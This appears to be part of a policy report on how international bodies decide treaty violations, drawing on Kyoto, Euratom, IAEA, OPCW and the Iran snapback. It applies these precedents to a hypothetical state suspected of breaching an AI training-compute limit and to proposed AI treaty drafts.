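- A country with faulty accounts received a declaration of non-compliance and had three months to submit a plan.
- A country that did not meet the conditions for emissions trading lost access to it.

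To avoid the first penalty, a country could keep buying allowances for 100 days after the final expert review. The rules also gave suspended countries a way to have their suspension lifted. The Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of campaign groups, says a bloc of industrialised countries outside the EU fought hard for this at the talks in Marrakech. It took this as a sign that they expected the rulings to bind them.

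A country could appeal only against a ruling on its cap, only on the ground that it had been denied due process, and only within 45 days. The conference could override the ruling by a three-quarters vote, but then had to send the case back to the branch, so governments could correct an unfair procedure but not retry the case themselves. The ruling remained in force during the appeal.

A country determined to resist the penalties could have argued that they were not binding. Article 18 of the protocol requires an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision. Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment, but the parties never adopted one.

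### Greece loses its trading rights

Greece was the first country the branch ruled against. The case concerned how Greece estimated and reported its emissions, and nobody had accused it of exceeding its cap. Every industrialised country had to have a reliable national system for estimating emissions, and Greece was changing the people who ran its system when the reviewers came. In 2007 the environment ministry took over the technical work from a contractor, and by early 2008 part of it had moved to another contractor. The reviewers could not meet the new staff. Greece had also submitted one annual inventory seven months late.

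The committee received the reviewers' question on 31 December 2007. On 22 January the branch decided to proceed, and it later invited four experts, two of them from the team that had reviewed Greece. After a two-day hearing, it adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance by consensus on 6 March. Greece replied in April and submitted its next inventory on time. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), dated 17 April, states that submitting on time did not by itself prove that the system worked. Eight members voted to confirm the finding, and Lefeber voted against.

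The ruling took 108 days. It declared Greece in non-compliance, ordered a plan and immediately suspended Greece from emissions trading. Greece could not appeal because the case did not concern its emissions cap.

The branch found Greece's first plan inadequate and asked for a revised one. Meanwhile, a review team visited the country, met the staff and found that the new system worked. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), the members restored Greece's trading rights by consensus on 13 November, 17 days after Greece applied. They relied on the new review, the same kind of technical evidence that had started the case. The process of restoring Syria's rights at the OPCW was much less orderly.

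The case is good evidence that independent members can rule quickly on a technical question and end a penalty once the problem is fixed. It is weak evidence about larger disputes because Greece had to give up little. It kept its allowance, did not have to close any power stations, and could correct the fault by organising its officials better.

The branch could also clear a country. In June 2008, it dropped a case about Canada's registry of emissions allowances two months after receiving it. It later ruled against Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, among others, mostly over their emissions accounts.

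### Canada withdraws, and the Paris Agreement drops the penalties

Canada's larger problem was its cap, a promise to bring emissions down to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 Peter Kent, the environment minister, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol. He put the cost of compliance at about 14 billion Canadian dollars and complained that the treaty did not cover the largest emitters, the United States and China. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, shortly before the period covered by the cap ended, so the enforcement branch never had a chance to rule on whether Canada had exceeded the cap.

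The threat of a ruling did not keep Canada in the protocol, though the branch's penalty may not have been why it left, since meeting the cap was already expensive. The penalty was also weaker than it looked, because the branch deducted it from a country's next allowance, and each country could refuse to accept another cap. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no target for 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set the targets for those years entered into force only on 31 December 2020.

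The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own emissions target and does not legally require the country to meet it. Article 15 creates a committee of 12 experts whose work must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case itself if a country fails to submit a target or a required report, which Kyoto's branch could not do. It may then talk to the country, recommend a plan or publish findings of fact. It cannot rule that a country's target is too weak or that the country missed it.

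The Paris Agreement's negotiators wanted nearly every country to join, including China, India and the United States, and creating a compliance committee with no power to penalize countries helped make that possible. The Kyoto Protocol's penalties had applied to a much smaller group. An AI agreement could hardly copy the Paris approach in full, because a limit on training runs only works if it is the same for everyone and somebody can say when a country has broken it.

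### The European Commission's power over nuclear companies

The older model is the 1957 Euratom Treaty, which makes the European Commission responsible for checking that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use. Each EU country nominates one commissioner, but the commissioners may not take instructions from governments.

The Commission has its own inspectors, who may enter relevant sites and see records at all times under the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). If someone refuses, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can order the inspection itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. It has rarely had to compel an inspection. A British minister told parliament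 in 1991 that the Commission had never applied for an order against a site in the United Kingdom, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1991).

Article 83 lets the Commission impose four sanctions on a company, in rising order of severity:

1. A warning.
2. The loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help.
3. Outside administration for up to four months, under people whom the Commission and the national government choose together.
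4. The loss of some or all of its nuclear material.

The treaty has a different procedure for governments. The Commission can tell a member state to end a violation by a deadline, but if the state doesn't, the Commission has to go to court.

### Uranium in the "empty" containers

In May 1990, workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel company in Lingen, Germany, left a pallet of containers in the wrong place. The containers still held about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, but another employee assumed they were empty, replaced the radioactivity labels and sent them off with 72 empty ones. The shipment went by lorry to Luxembourg and by air to Seattle. On 15 May the company's American parent found the uranium during a routine radiation check. The German company told the Commission the next day.

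After a hearing, the European Commission ruled on 1 August that the company had failed to give notice of an export and had broken two record-keeping rules. In *90/413/Euratom* (1990), the Commission accepted that nobody had intended to divert the material, but considered the negligence too serious for a warning, partly because the shipment contained a significant quantity of enriched uranium. It also wanted to prevent a repeat, since the company shipped containers regularly. The Commission placed the company under administration for four months, limited to nuclear safeguards. The administrators could see every document and give instructions to managers and staff.

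The German government agreed to the choice of administrators in a letter of 15 August, and they started work on 21 August (European Commission, 1990). The company went to court on 6 October. Under the treaty, such an appeal suspends a sanction unless the court orders otherwise, so the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. The company had said it did not oppose letting the administration finish. The European Court of Justice granted the Commission's request on 7 December, two weeks before the four-month administration was due to end (*Order of the Court*, 1990). The court gave its judgment more than two years after the administration ended (*Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities*, 1993).

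Full court review protects a company better than Kyoto's narrow appeal did, but the review can take longer than the sanction lasts. In practice, the rule on whether filing a case suspends the sanction matters more than the final judgment. A company could have stopped the administrators for two months just by filing a case.

### What made these rulings acceptable

Both bodies enforced narrow duties, many of them numerical, which helped. But Greece's case depended on whether its staff were competent and its arrangements would last, which could not be decided by formula. Governments still accepted the ruling. Reviewers had examined Greece's system against published guidelines, and the branch had to explain its decision.

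A court does not seem essential, since Kyoto had none. It was probably more important for Euratom, where an outside body could take control of part of a private business. EU countries had also already accepted a common court with power over many other subjects.

The modest stakes are a better explanation for compliance. Greece lost trading rights for seven months, and the German company had to accept supervision of its record-keeping. Canada withdrew when it faced a bill in the billions. Euratom's sanctions also fall on companies, which cannot withdraw from a treaty and whose governments may welcome help in controlling them.

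Even in Europe, this power does not extend to military uses. The Euratom Treaty excludes material meant for defence once it is being specially processed for that purpose. The European Court of Justice (2005) held that the treaty does not cover military installations, and so ruled against the Commission in a dispute over a British military reactor in London.

An AI compute limit would share some of these conditions. The limit is a number, although deciding which training runs to count together takes judgement. Private companies own most of the largest AI data centres, so a board could direct many of its rulings at them. But the United States and China have no common court like the EU's, and the stakes would be high if governments believed the next model could decide their security. Many governments would also want to exempt military computing, which could leave the most worrying sites outside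 the board's reach.

### State A before an independent board

A Kyoto-style board would hear State A's case and then explain in writing whether eight related training runs count as one. Other companies and governments could follow that reasoning in future. But even Kyoto's fast timetable of 14 weeks would be too slow. In that time, the site with 10,000 chips could perform about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 33 times the limit for a single run. Under the ordinary timetable, it could perform 84 times the limit. Drafters would need to let the board order a pause before it hears the full case.

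They would also need to choose Kyoto's rule, which keeps an order in force during an appeal, over Euratom's, which suspends it. If an appeal suspended the order for 62 days, the time the German company's case waited for the court's enforcement order, the site could do another 21 times the permitted amount. Even the three days a European judge has to approve an inspection would be just long enough for one run at the limit.

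Euratom's sanctions would be more useful if a company ran the site. Without accusing State A of anything, the board could put the site's record-keeping under outside administrators, who would have the right to read the missing logs. State A could help choose them. If the government ran the site, the board would have no company to supervise. State A could also call the site a military installation, and under a European-style exemption the administrators might never get in.

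## How much proof and how many votes a finding needs

State A's inspectors have three weeks of records that suggest training took place, but no proof that it did. Whether a board could find a violation on that evidence depends on how much proof the treaty demands, who has to supply it and how many members must agree.

### Standards of proof in existing treaties

Nuclear inspectors are unlikely to catch a government in the act of building a bomb. According to Carlson, the governments that negotiated the model safeguards agreement for NPT members doubted that the IAEA could ever prove that a state had diverted nuclear material. So in paragraph 19 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), they let the agency's Board report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that the state diverted no nuclear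 material to weapons. The Board must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

A gap in the agency's knowledge is much easier to establish than diversion. Read literally, paragraph 19 might cover a country just because inspections there went poorly for a year. Carlson reads it more narrowly, because the negotiators also wanted to protect states against trivial complaints. In his view, the Board cannot infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what some material was for. It needs enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not, unless the state has refused to cooperate.

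The OPCW's Syria team had to make a more specific claim, that a particular air force had dropped particular bombs. Arms Control Law reported that the team named the Syrian government on "reasonable grounds to believe". UN commissions of inquiry often use the same standard, which lawyers generally place below the balance of probabilities. The earlier joint inquiry by the OPCW and the UN had graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, so governments could see how confident it was in each case.

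| Standard | What somebody has to show | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Not able to verify | The agency cannot rule out diversion, even after the state has had a chance to explain | IAEA Board, under paragraph 19 |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable evidence that would lead a careful person to believe the accusation | The OPCW's Syria team |
| Balance of probabilities | The violation is more likely than not | International fact-finding in general, according to Carlson |
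| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other reasonable explanation fits the evidence | Criminal courts |

In its June 2025 findings against Iran, the IAEA's Board relied on paragraph 19 as well as its ordinary power to find non-compliance. The resolution describes the report to the Security Council as "required" under the Statute and "also provided for" in Iran's version of paragraph 19. The difference reflects an old ambiguity, since under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but under paragraph 19 it "may" report an inability to verify. Carlson thinks the negotiators chose "may" to confirm that the Board had this power, not to let it ignore a violation it had found.

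Paragraph 19 findings are also harder to challenge. A state can normally take a dispute about its safeguards agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both sides. Paragraph 22 of the IAEA model excludes the Board's paragraph 19 findings from this arbitration. The Board can therefore act on weaker evidence in cases that no arbitrator may review, so the state's right to explain itself first matters a lot.

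### Making the refusal of access a violation

A state that breaks an agreement usually controls the evidence. If inspectors had to prove the violation without its help, its best defence would be to refuse them access. Treaty drafters have therefore obliged the inspected state to cooperate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state facing a challenge inspection has both the right and the obligation to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". The test-ban treaty (CTBTO, 2023) contains the same duty. It lets the state protect unrelated secrets but forbids it to use that protection to conceal a violation. Both treaties also require inspectors to report how much access they received.

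Carlson goes further and argues that if a state prevents the agency from doing its work, the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether the state diverted anything. He would also shift the burden of proof when a state fails to declare nuclear material. The Board would presume that the failure might be part of a plan to divert the material, and the state would have to show otherwise, for example by showing that its staff were badly trained or had misunderstood the rules. The Board would then consider how much material was involved, how pure it was and whether it fitted a plausible route to a weapon.

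A board can more easily show that a state has refused if it first orders a specific action. Paragraph 18 lets the IAEA's Board declare an action "essential and urgent", and the state must then take it without delay, even if it has started a formal dispute. The Board made such demands of Iran in June and November 2024. By June 2025, it could point to specific requests that Iran had not met, including one for the current location of contaminated equipment.

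But shifting the burden of proof can leave an innocent state unable to clear itself. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons in the 1990s without keeping adequate records, so in 2003 it could not prove that they were gone. A duty to cooperate is fairer if it requires things a government can do, such as opening a building or letting inspectors read one site's logs, than if it requires State A to prove that it never trained a large model anywhere.

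### Weighing a false finding against a missed violation

How sure a board should be before it finds a violation depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the state broke the agreement, C_f the harm from a false finding and C_m the harm from missing a real violation.

- If the board makes a finding, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f.
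- If it makes no finding, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_m.
- A finding is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m.
- Rearranging gives C_f < p × (C_f + C_m), or p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| C_f : C_m | Calculation | Find a violation if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 1 / (1 + 4) | 0.20 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.50 |
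| 3 : 1 | 3 / (3 + 1) | 0.75 |
| 10 : 1 | 10 / (10 + 1) | 0.91 |

The balance of probabilities is the right standard only if wrongly finding a violation is as bad as missing a real one. The last row matches the English legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

The formula assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that the board must choose immediately. In practice, the board can often wait for more evidence or take a smaller step first. The formula also shows why the proof required for a finding should depend on its consequences. If a finding only leads to more inspections, C_f is small and moderate suspicion is enough. If it triggers automatic sanctions, as Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear cases, or gives rivals an excuse for war, C_f is much larger and the board should want stronger evidence.

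Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a false finding or a missed violation would do, and governments will disagree about it. War on the Rocks gives an example from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A board's members may likewise agree on the evidence and still vote differently because they fear different mistakes.

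### State A and the two thresholds

A sensor alarm would rarely justify a finding by itself. Suppose the agreement covers 1,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the limit, and the sensors flag 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. They would flag 9 violators and about 50 innocent sites, so a flagged site would have roughly a 15% chance of being in violation, which is below even the 0.20 threshold. Inspectors would need to examine the site before the board could reasonably act.

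They have done so at State A's site. Suppose they put the chance that the chips were training a model at 80%, and the chance that at least one run exceeded the limit, if the chips were training a model, at 75%. The probability of the main violation is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. A board would find State A in violation if it considered a missed violation four times as bad as a false finding, but not if it considered a false finding three times as bad as a missed violation.

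State A's refusal to show its logs is also evidence. Suppose a guilty state would refuse 90% of the time, and an innocent one would refuse 30% of the time to protect trade secrets. A guilty state is then three times as likely to refuse, so the refusal triples the odds of a violation from 1.5 to 1 (a probability of 0.6) to 4.5 to 1 (about 0.82). This passes the stricter threshold of 0.75.

These percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on how often innocent states refuse. If they refused 60% of the time, the probability would rise only to about 0.69, and the stricter board still could not act. Offering a secure computer at the site is therefore useful even if State A turns it down. An innocent state has less reason to refuse an inspection that protects its code, so a refusal is stronger evidence of a violation.

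The board could avoid these estimates by ruling only on the false declaration and the withheld logs. If the agreement prohibits both, the evidence would meet almost any standard of proof.

### How the counting rule decides the outcome

A voting rule also affects how much proof a finding needs in practice. On a board of 35, for example, 20 members might vote for a finding if the probability of a violation is above 0.50, and the other 15 only if it is above 0.75. If the evidence puts the probability at 0.60, the finding gets 20 votes, which is enough under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule, which requires 24. The two-thirds rule in effect raises the standard of proof to 0.75, because the finding needs votes from at least four of the more cautious members.

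The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a majority of members "present and voting", according to the text of the Statute in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), East Germany's law gazette. The Board's 2011 vote on Syria shows that abstentions don't count as votes under this rule. The resolution passed with 17 votes in favour, six against and 11 abstentions. It would have failed if the abstentions had counted, because 17 is only half of 34. The same clause requires a two-thirds majority to set the agency's budget, which is more than the Board needs to declare a country in violation.

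Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the OPCW's Executive Council needs the support of two-thirds of all its members, not just of those voting. Its 2020 decision on Syria got 29 votes out of 41, one more than the 28 it needed. The IAEA Board's decision to report Iran in September 2026 passed by 23 to 3. The Council's rule would have required 24 votes on the 35-member Board, so the resolution would have failed by one.

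The table applies stricter rules to the IAEA Board's recorded votes on findings and reports. Votes are in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Decision | Vote | Majority of those voting | Majority of all 35 (18 votes) | Two-thirds of all 35 (24 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, finding, 1993 | 28–2–4 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Iran, finding, 2005 | 22–1–12 | Passes | Passes | Fails by 2 |
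| Iran, report, 2006 | 27–3–5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Syria, finding, 2011 | 17–6–11 | Passes | Fails by 1 | Fails by 7 |
| Iran, finding, 2025 | 19–3–11 | Passes | Passes | Fails by 5 |
| Iran, report, 2026 | 23–3–8 | Passes | Passes | Fails by 1 |

Of the four findings in the table, only the one against North Korea would have passed under the OPCW's two-thirds rule. The finding against Syria would have failed even if it had needed only a majority of all members. Yet the agency had concluded before the vote that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and evidence that emerged after Assad's fall supported this. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a stricter rule, because the sponsors would have lobbied harder or softened their text, and some members who abstained might have voted in favour. Still, a two-thirds rule would have made it harder to reach findings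 that turned out to be right, and the Board's few cases contain no clear example of a false finding that the rule would have prevented.

A higher voting threshold has a political advantage. A finding with broad support is harder for the accused state to blame on a hostile bloc, and the members who voted for it are more likely to act on it. But the threshold only prevents the board from making a finding without broad support, and cannot create that support.

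### Abstention, quorum and consensus

An abstention on the OPCW's Council works like a vote against, so an accused state can block a finding by persuading 14 of the 41 members to withhold their support. Those members don't have to defend the accused state in public, and many governments would find it easier to abstain than to vote against a finding about nerve gas.

Shortly before the OPCW's Conference suspended Syria's rights in 2021, a memo from FDD (2021), a hawkish think tank in Washington, counted 38 OPCW members that frequently abstained and 27 that tended to vote with Russia and other US adversaries. It urged the United States to use its good relations with many of the abstainers to win their votes. That made particular sense for the Council, where an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting,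 so abstentions don't directly count against it. The Conference suspended Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, or 85% of the votes cast. If it had needed two-thirds of all 193 parties, or 129 votes, the 34 abstentions and dozens of absences would have blocked the suspension.

A state can also lose its vote in the OPCW if it owes two full years of contributions, unless the Conference accepts that it could not pay. But the Council's threshold is a share of all its members, and the rules appear to count a member that has lost its vote towards that total, so its missing vote has the same effect as a vote against.

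A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present. The 1974 text of the IAEA's Statute sets it at two-thirds of the Board, which is 24 of the present 35. Twelve members could therefore prevent a vote by staying away. A majority of the parties is enough for the OPCW's Conference.

A failed vote can cause a long delay. Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997), the Council may not reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of its members agree. The rule stops a losing side from forcing the same vote every week. But in four months, State A's site could perform about 41 times the computation allowed in a single run. An AI agreement would need at least an exception for new evidence.

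Most bodies try to avoid voting. According to the OPCW's page *Executive Council*, the Council has generally worked by consensus, meaning that it adopts a decision if no member formally objects. Consensus gives a decision more authority, but it also gives every member a veto if the body cannot fall back on a vote. An accused state can also object that a vote lacked consensus, even if the rules did not require it. The Board's rules did not, but after the Board reported Iran in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that it had adopted yet another political resolution "nonconsensually", as Murphy reported.

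The 24-hour wait before a vote in the OPCW's Conference is a sensible compromise, because it gives an objecting state one more day to negotiate without letting it block the decision by itself.

### Whether the accused may vote

Treaty bodies do not always bar an accused member from voting on its own case. The 1974 text of the IAEA Statute gives each member of the agency's Board one vote, and that clause makes no exception for an accused member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but permanent members have mostly ignored this rule. Russia and the United States both voted on Russia's 2022 complaint about biological weapons.

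The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties have clearer rules about the role of the states involved in an inspection. When the OPCW's Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, neither the state that requested it nor the state facing it may take part. The test-ban treaty lets both states join its own council's discussions of an inspection, but neither may vote.

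Barring both the accuser and the accused from voting can affect one more than the other. Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour. Barring the accused changes nothing, since it would not have voted in favour anyway, but barring the accuser removes a certain supporter. The effect is reversed at the OPCW, where members vote to stop an inspection, because the accused would vote to stop it and the accuser would not.

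These exclusions cover inspections, but it is less clear whether the accused state can vote on the final judgement. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives both states the right to "participate in the review process" after a challenge inspection, without saying whether that includes voting. One vote would rarely matter in a body of 41, but the 2020 decision on Syria passed with only one to spare. An AI agreement could bar the accused from voting on its own case and leave its seat out of the total used to set the threshold. Otherwise, under a two-thirds rule, its missing vote would have the same effect as a vote against. The accused would still need a right to speak and to answer the evidence, and its allies could vote.

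### What happens when members cannot agree

Every voting rule has a default, which is what happens if neither side gets enough votes. Negotiators sometimes call the two main options a red light and a green light. Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, while a green-light rule requires the council's approval before the inspection can begin.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red-light rule for challenge inspections, meaning that an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to stop it. The Council may stop one only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The test-ban treaty has a green-light rule, under which at least 30 of its council's 51 members must approve an inspection within 96 hours, or preparations end. An earlier draft required a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised the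 number to win China's support.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the council | 41 | 51 |
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | The inspection does not happen |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Members who can secure the default by withholding their votes | 11 | 22 |

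Suppose 25 council members want to inspect State A's site and all the others oppose it or abstain. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead, because at most 16 members could vote to stop it, fewer than the 31 needed. Under the test-ban rule, the 25 supporters would be five votes short of approving the inspection, so it would not take place.

The test-ban treaty switches to a red-light rule once an inspection has begun. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the council's approval and continue unless a majority of all council members votes to stop them. The council must still approve more intrusive or longer work, such as drilling or an extension beyond 60 days. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the state that made it pay for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or sit on the council. These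 penalties could make a red-light rule more acceptable by discouraging states from misusing it.

Drafters can use the same method for rulings as for inspections. In the World Trade Organization, the members adopt a panel's ruling on a trade dispute unless they all agree to reject it. The winning side would have to agree too, so a rejection practically never happens. Before 1995, adoption required every member's agreement, so the losing country could block a ruling. Under the current rule, a losing country can still delay a ruling by appealing, because the ruling does not take effect until the appeal ends. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and in December 2019 the appeals body no longer had enough members to hear a case. An appeal could then stall a ruling indefinitely. Drafters who choose an automatic rule therefore also have to prevent a single government from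 disabling an institution the rule depends on.

### The snapback in the Iran deal

The best-known default rule in arms control comes from the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. The deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators' solution, known as the snapback, turned the veto around. Security Council Resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

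1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

In the second step, the resolution to continue the sanctions relief needed nine votes and no veto, like any other decision of substance. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing it. The complaining state did not have to prove its case to anyone. The deal provided for about five weeks of prior talks, which could include a non-binding opinion from an advisory panel.

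The first attempt to use the snapback failed over who counted as a participant. The United States invoked it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected that a country that had left could no longer use the procedure, and the Council did not act on the US complaint. The Trump administration declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost no other government agreed. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

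France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, invoked the snapback on 28 August 2025. They had to act before 18 October, when the right to use it would expire. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The three governments offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps towards renewed inspections, but the Europeans did not think this met their conditions.

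On 19 September, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. With only four votes in favour, the resolution would have failed even without a veto. On 26 September, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the deal's deadlines by six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

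Russia and China made two main objections. The first was that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started it in January 2020 and that it had not resolved the problem. The second was that a state that has broken its own promises under a deal can't use that deal's remedies. The United States had left in 2018, and the Europeans had kept some sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans said they had kept the sanctions because Iran was already violating the limits.

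The second objection has some force, since the United States abandoned the deal before Iran exceeded its limits. But the Europeans had not left, and the resolution gave them a right to complain that didn't depend on a ruling about their own conduct. No neutral body existed to settle either point, so each side relied on its own reading. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that the Council's members were now living in parallel realities. In October 2025, Russia, China and Iran declared that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the sanctions had never lawfully returned.

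The snapback worked as its designers intended, because Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions. But it could not make them enforce those sanctions, which include an arms embargo, and Russia and China are the countries most likely to sell Iran major weapons.

An AI agreement could use a similar rule to suspend chip sales to State A unless a council voted to continue them. Thirty days would be too long, since the site could perform about ten times the permitted computation in that time. The rule would also let State B cut off its rival's supply on suspicion alone, which State A would be unlikely to accept. Drafters could require the inspectorate to confirm a simple fact first, such as that State A had missed a deadline to open its logs.

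## What proposed AI agreements say about who finds violations

As of late 2026, no international agreement limiting AI development is in force, so no body has the power to find violations of one. Researchers have written model treaties, two of which name the body that would find violations, set its voting rule, and give the accused state deadlines. One would let a majority of 15 governments decide, while the other would require the United States and China to agree.

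### What governments and companies have signed

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. That announcement and the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) both describe an independent body, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation on AI and its safe and fair development. Neither announcement mentions inspectors, limits on training or a procedure for deciding whether a member has kept its commitments.

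Europe has gone further in making AI law, though not in arms control. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, has a conference of the parties that can help settle disputes amicably but cannot rule on them. Inside the EU, the European Commission can fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but the act doesn't cover military systems.

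President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies only wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Its writer is a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government. The companies used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. The accord therefore gives an outside body almost no violations to find, because a company that skipped an audit would not have broken a promise.

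### The limits that both drafts would enforce

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Artificial superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The book's website offers a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a version called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which kept the main limits but changed the institutions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

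Both drafts set four limits:

- **10^24 FLOP:** no one may carry out a larger training run.
- **10^23 FLOP:** no one may do more than this in a single run of post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- **10^22 FLOP:** a state must report any larger run before it starts, and inspectors may monitor it.
- **16 H100-equivalents:** larger groups of chips must be in declared facilities under monitoring.

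The main limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation to train, respectively. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The drafters chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same computation achieves more.

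The chip limit supports the training limit. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

These rules would make the case against State A much simpler. The main difficulty so far has been whether eight runs of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP count as one. Both drafts set the threshold for advance reporting at 10^22 FLOP. Each of State A's runs was 90 times that size, and it reported none of them. Its site could pass the threshold in about 42 minutes, so inspectors would only need to show that the chips were training something substantial.

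The definitions also help determine how to treat the eight runs. If State A trained one model and then continued training it seven times, each later run would be post-training and would be nine times over the post-training limit. If State A was trying out different settings for the same model, the runs would probably count as one, because both drafts include large searches of this kind in their definition of a training run. If the runs produced eight unrelated models, each would stay under the main limit, but State A would still have broken the reporting rule.

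Both drafts close another loophole by counting operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the chips used, whichever gives the higher total. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a site that trained in 8-bit would reach the limit in about 35 hours instead of 70.

### A council of 15 that decides by majority

The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on its Executive Council, and the conference of the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, with no veto. Article XI covers the case where the Council "determines there was a Treaty violation", which states who finds violations more clearly than anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

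The voting rules are less clear. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* requires a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the Director-General and "a majority" for everything else, including findings. Two-thirds of the Council, or ten members, must take part for a vote to count. The article doesn't specify what the majority is a majority of, so the minimum number of votes for a finding depends on the interpretation:

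| Interpretation of "a majority" | Fewest votes for a finding |
|---|---|
| More than half of all 15 members | 8 |
| More than half of the members present, if ten attend | 6 |
| More than half of the votes cast, if ten attend and nine abstain | 1 |

In theory a finding could rest on a single vote, but a vote of three to two with five abstentions is easier to imagine. The rest of the text doesn't settle how many votes a finding needs. Article III requires a majority of members "present and voting" to change technical rules. Article X requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, which suggests eight votes. The text on findings uses neither phrase. On some readings, the Council could therefore need more votes to inspect a site than to declare its owner in violation.

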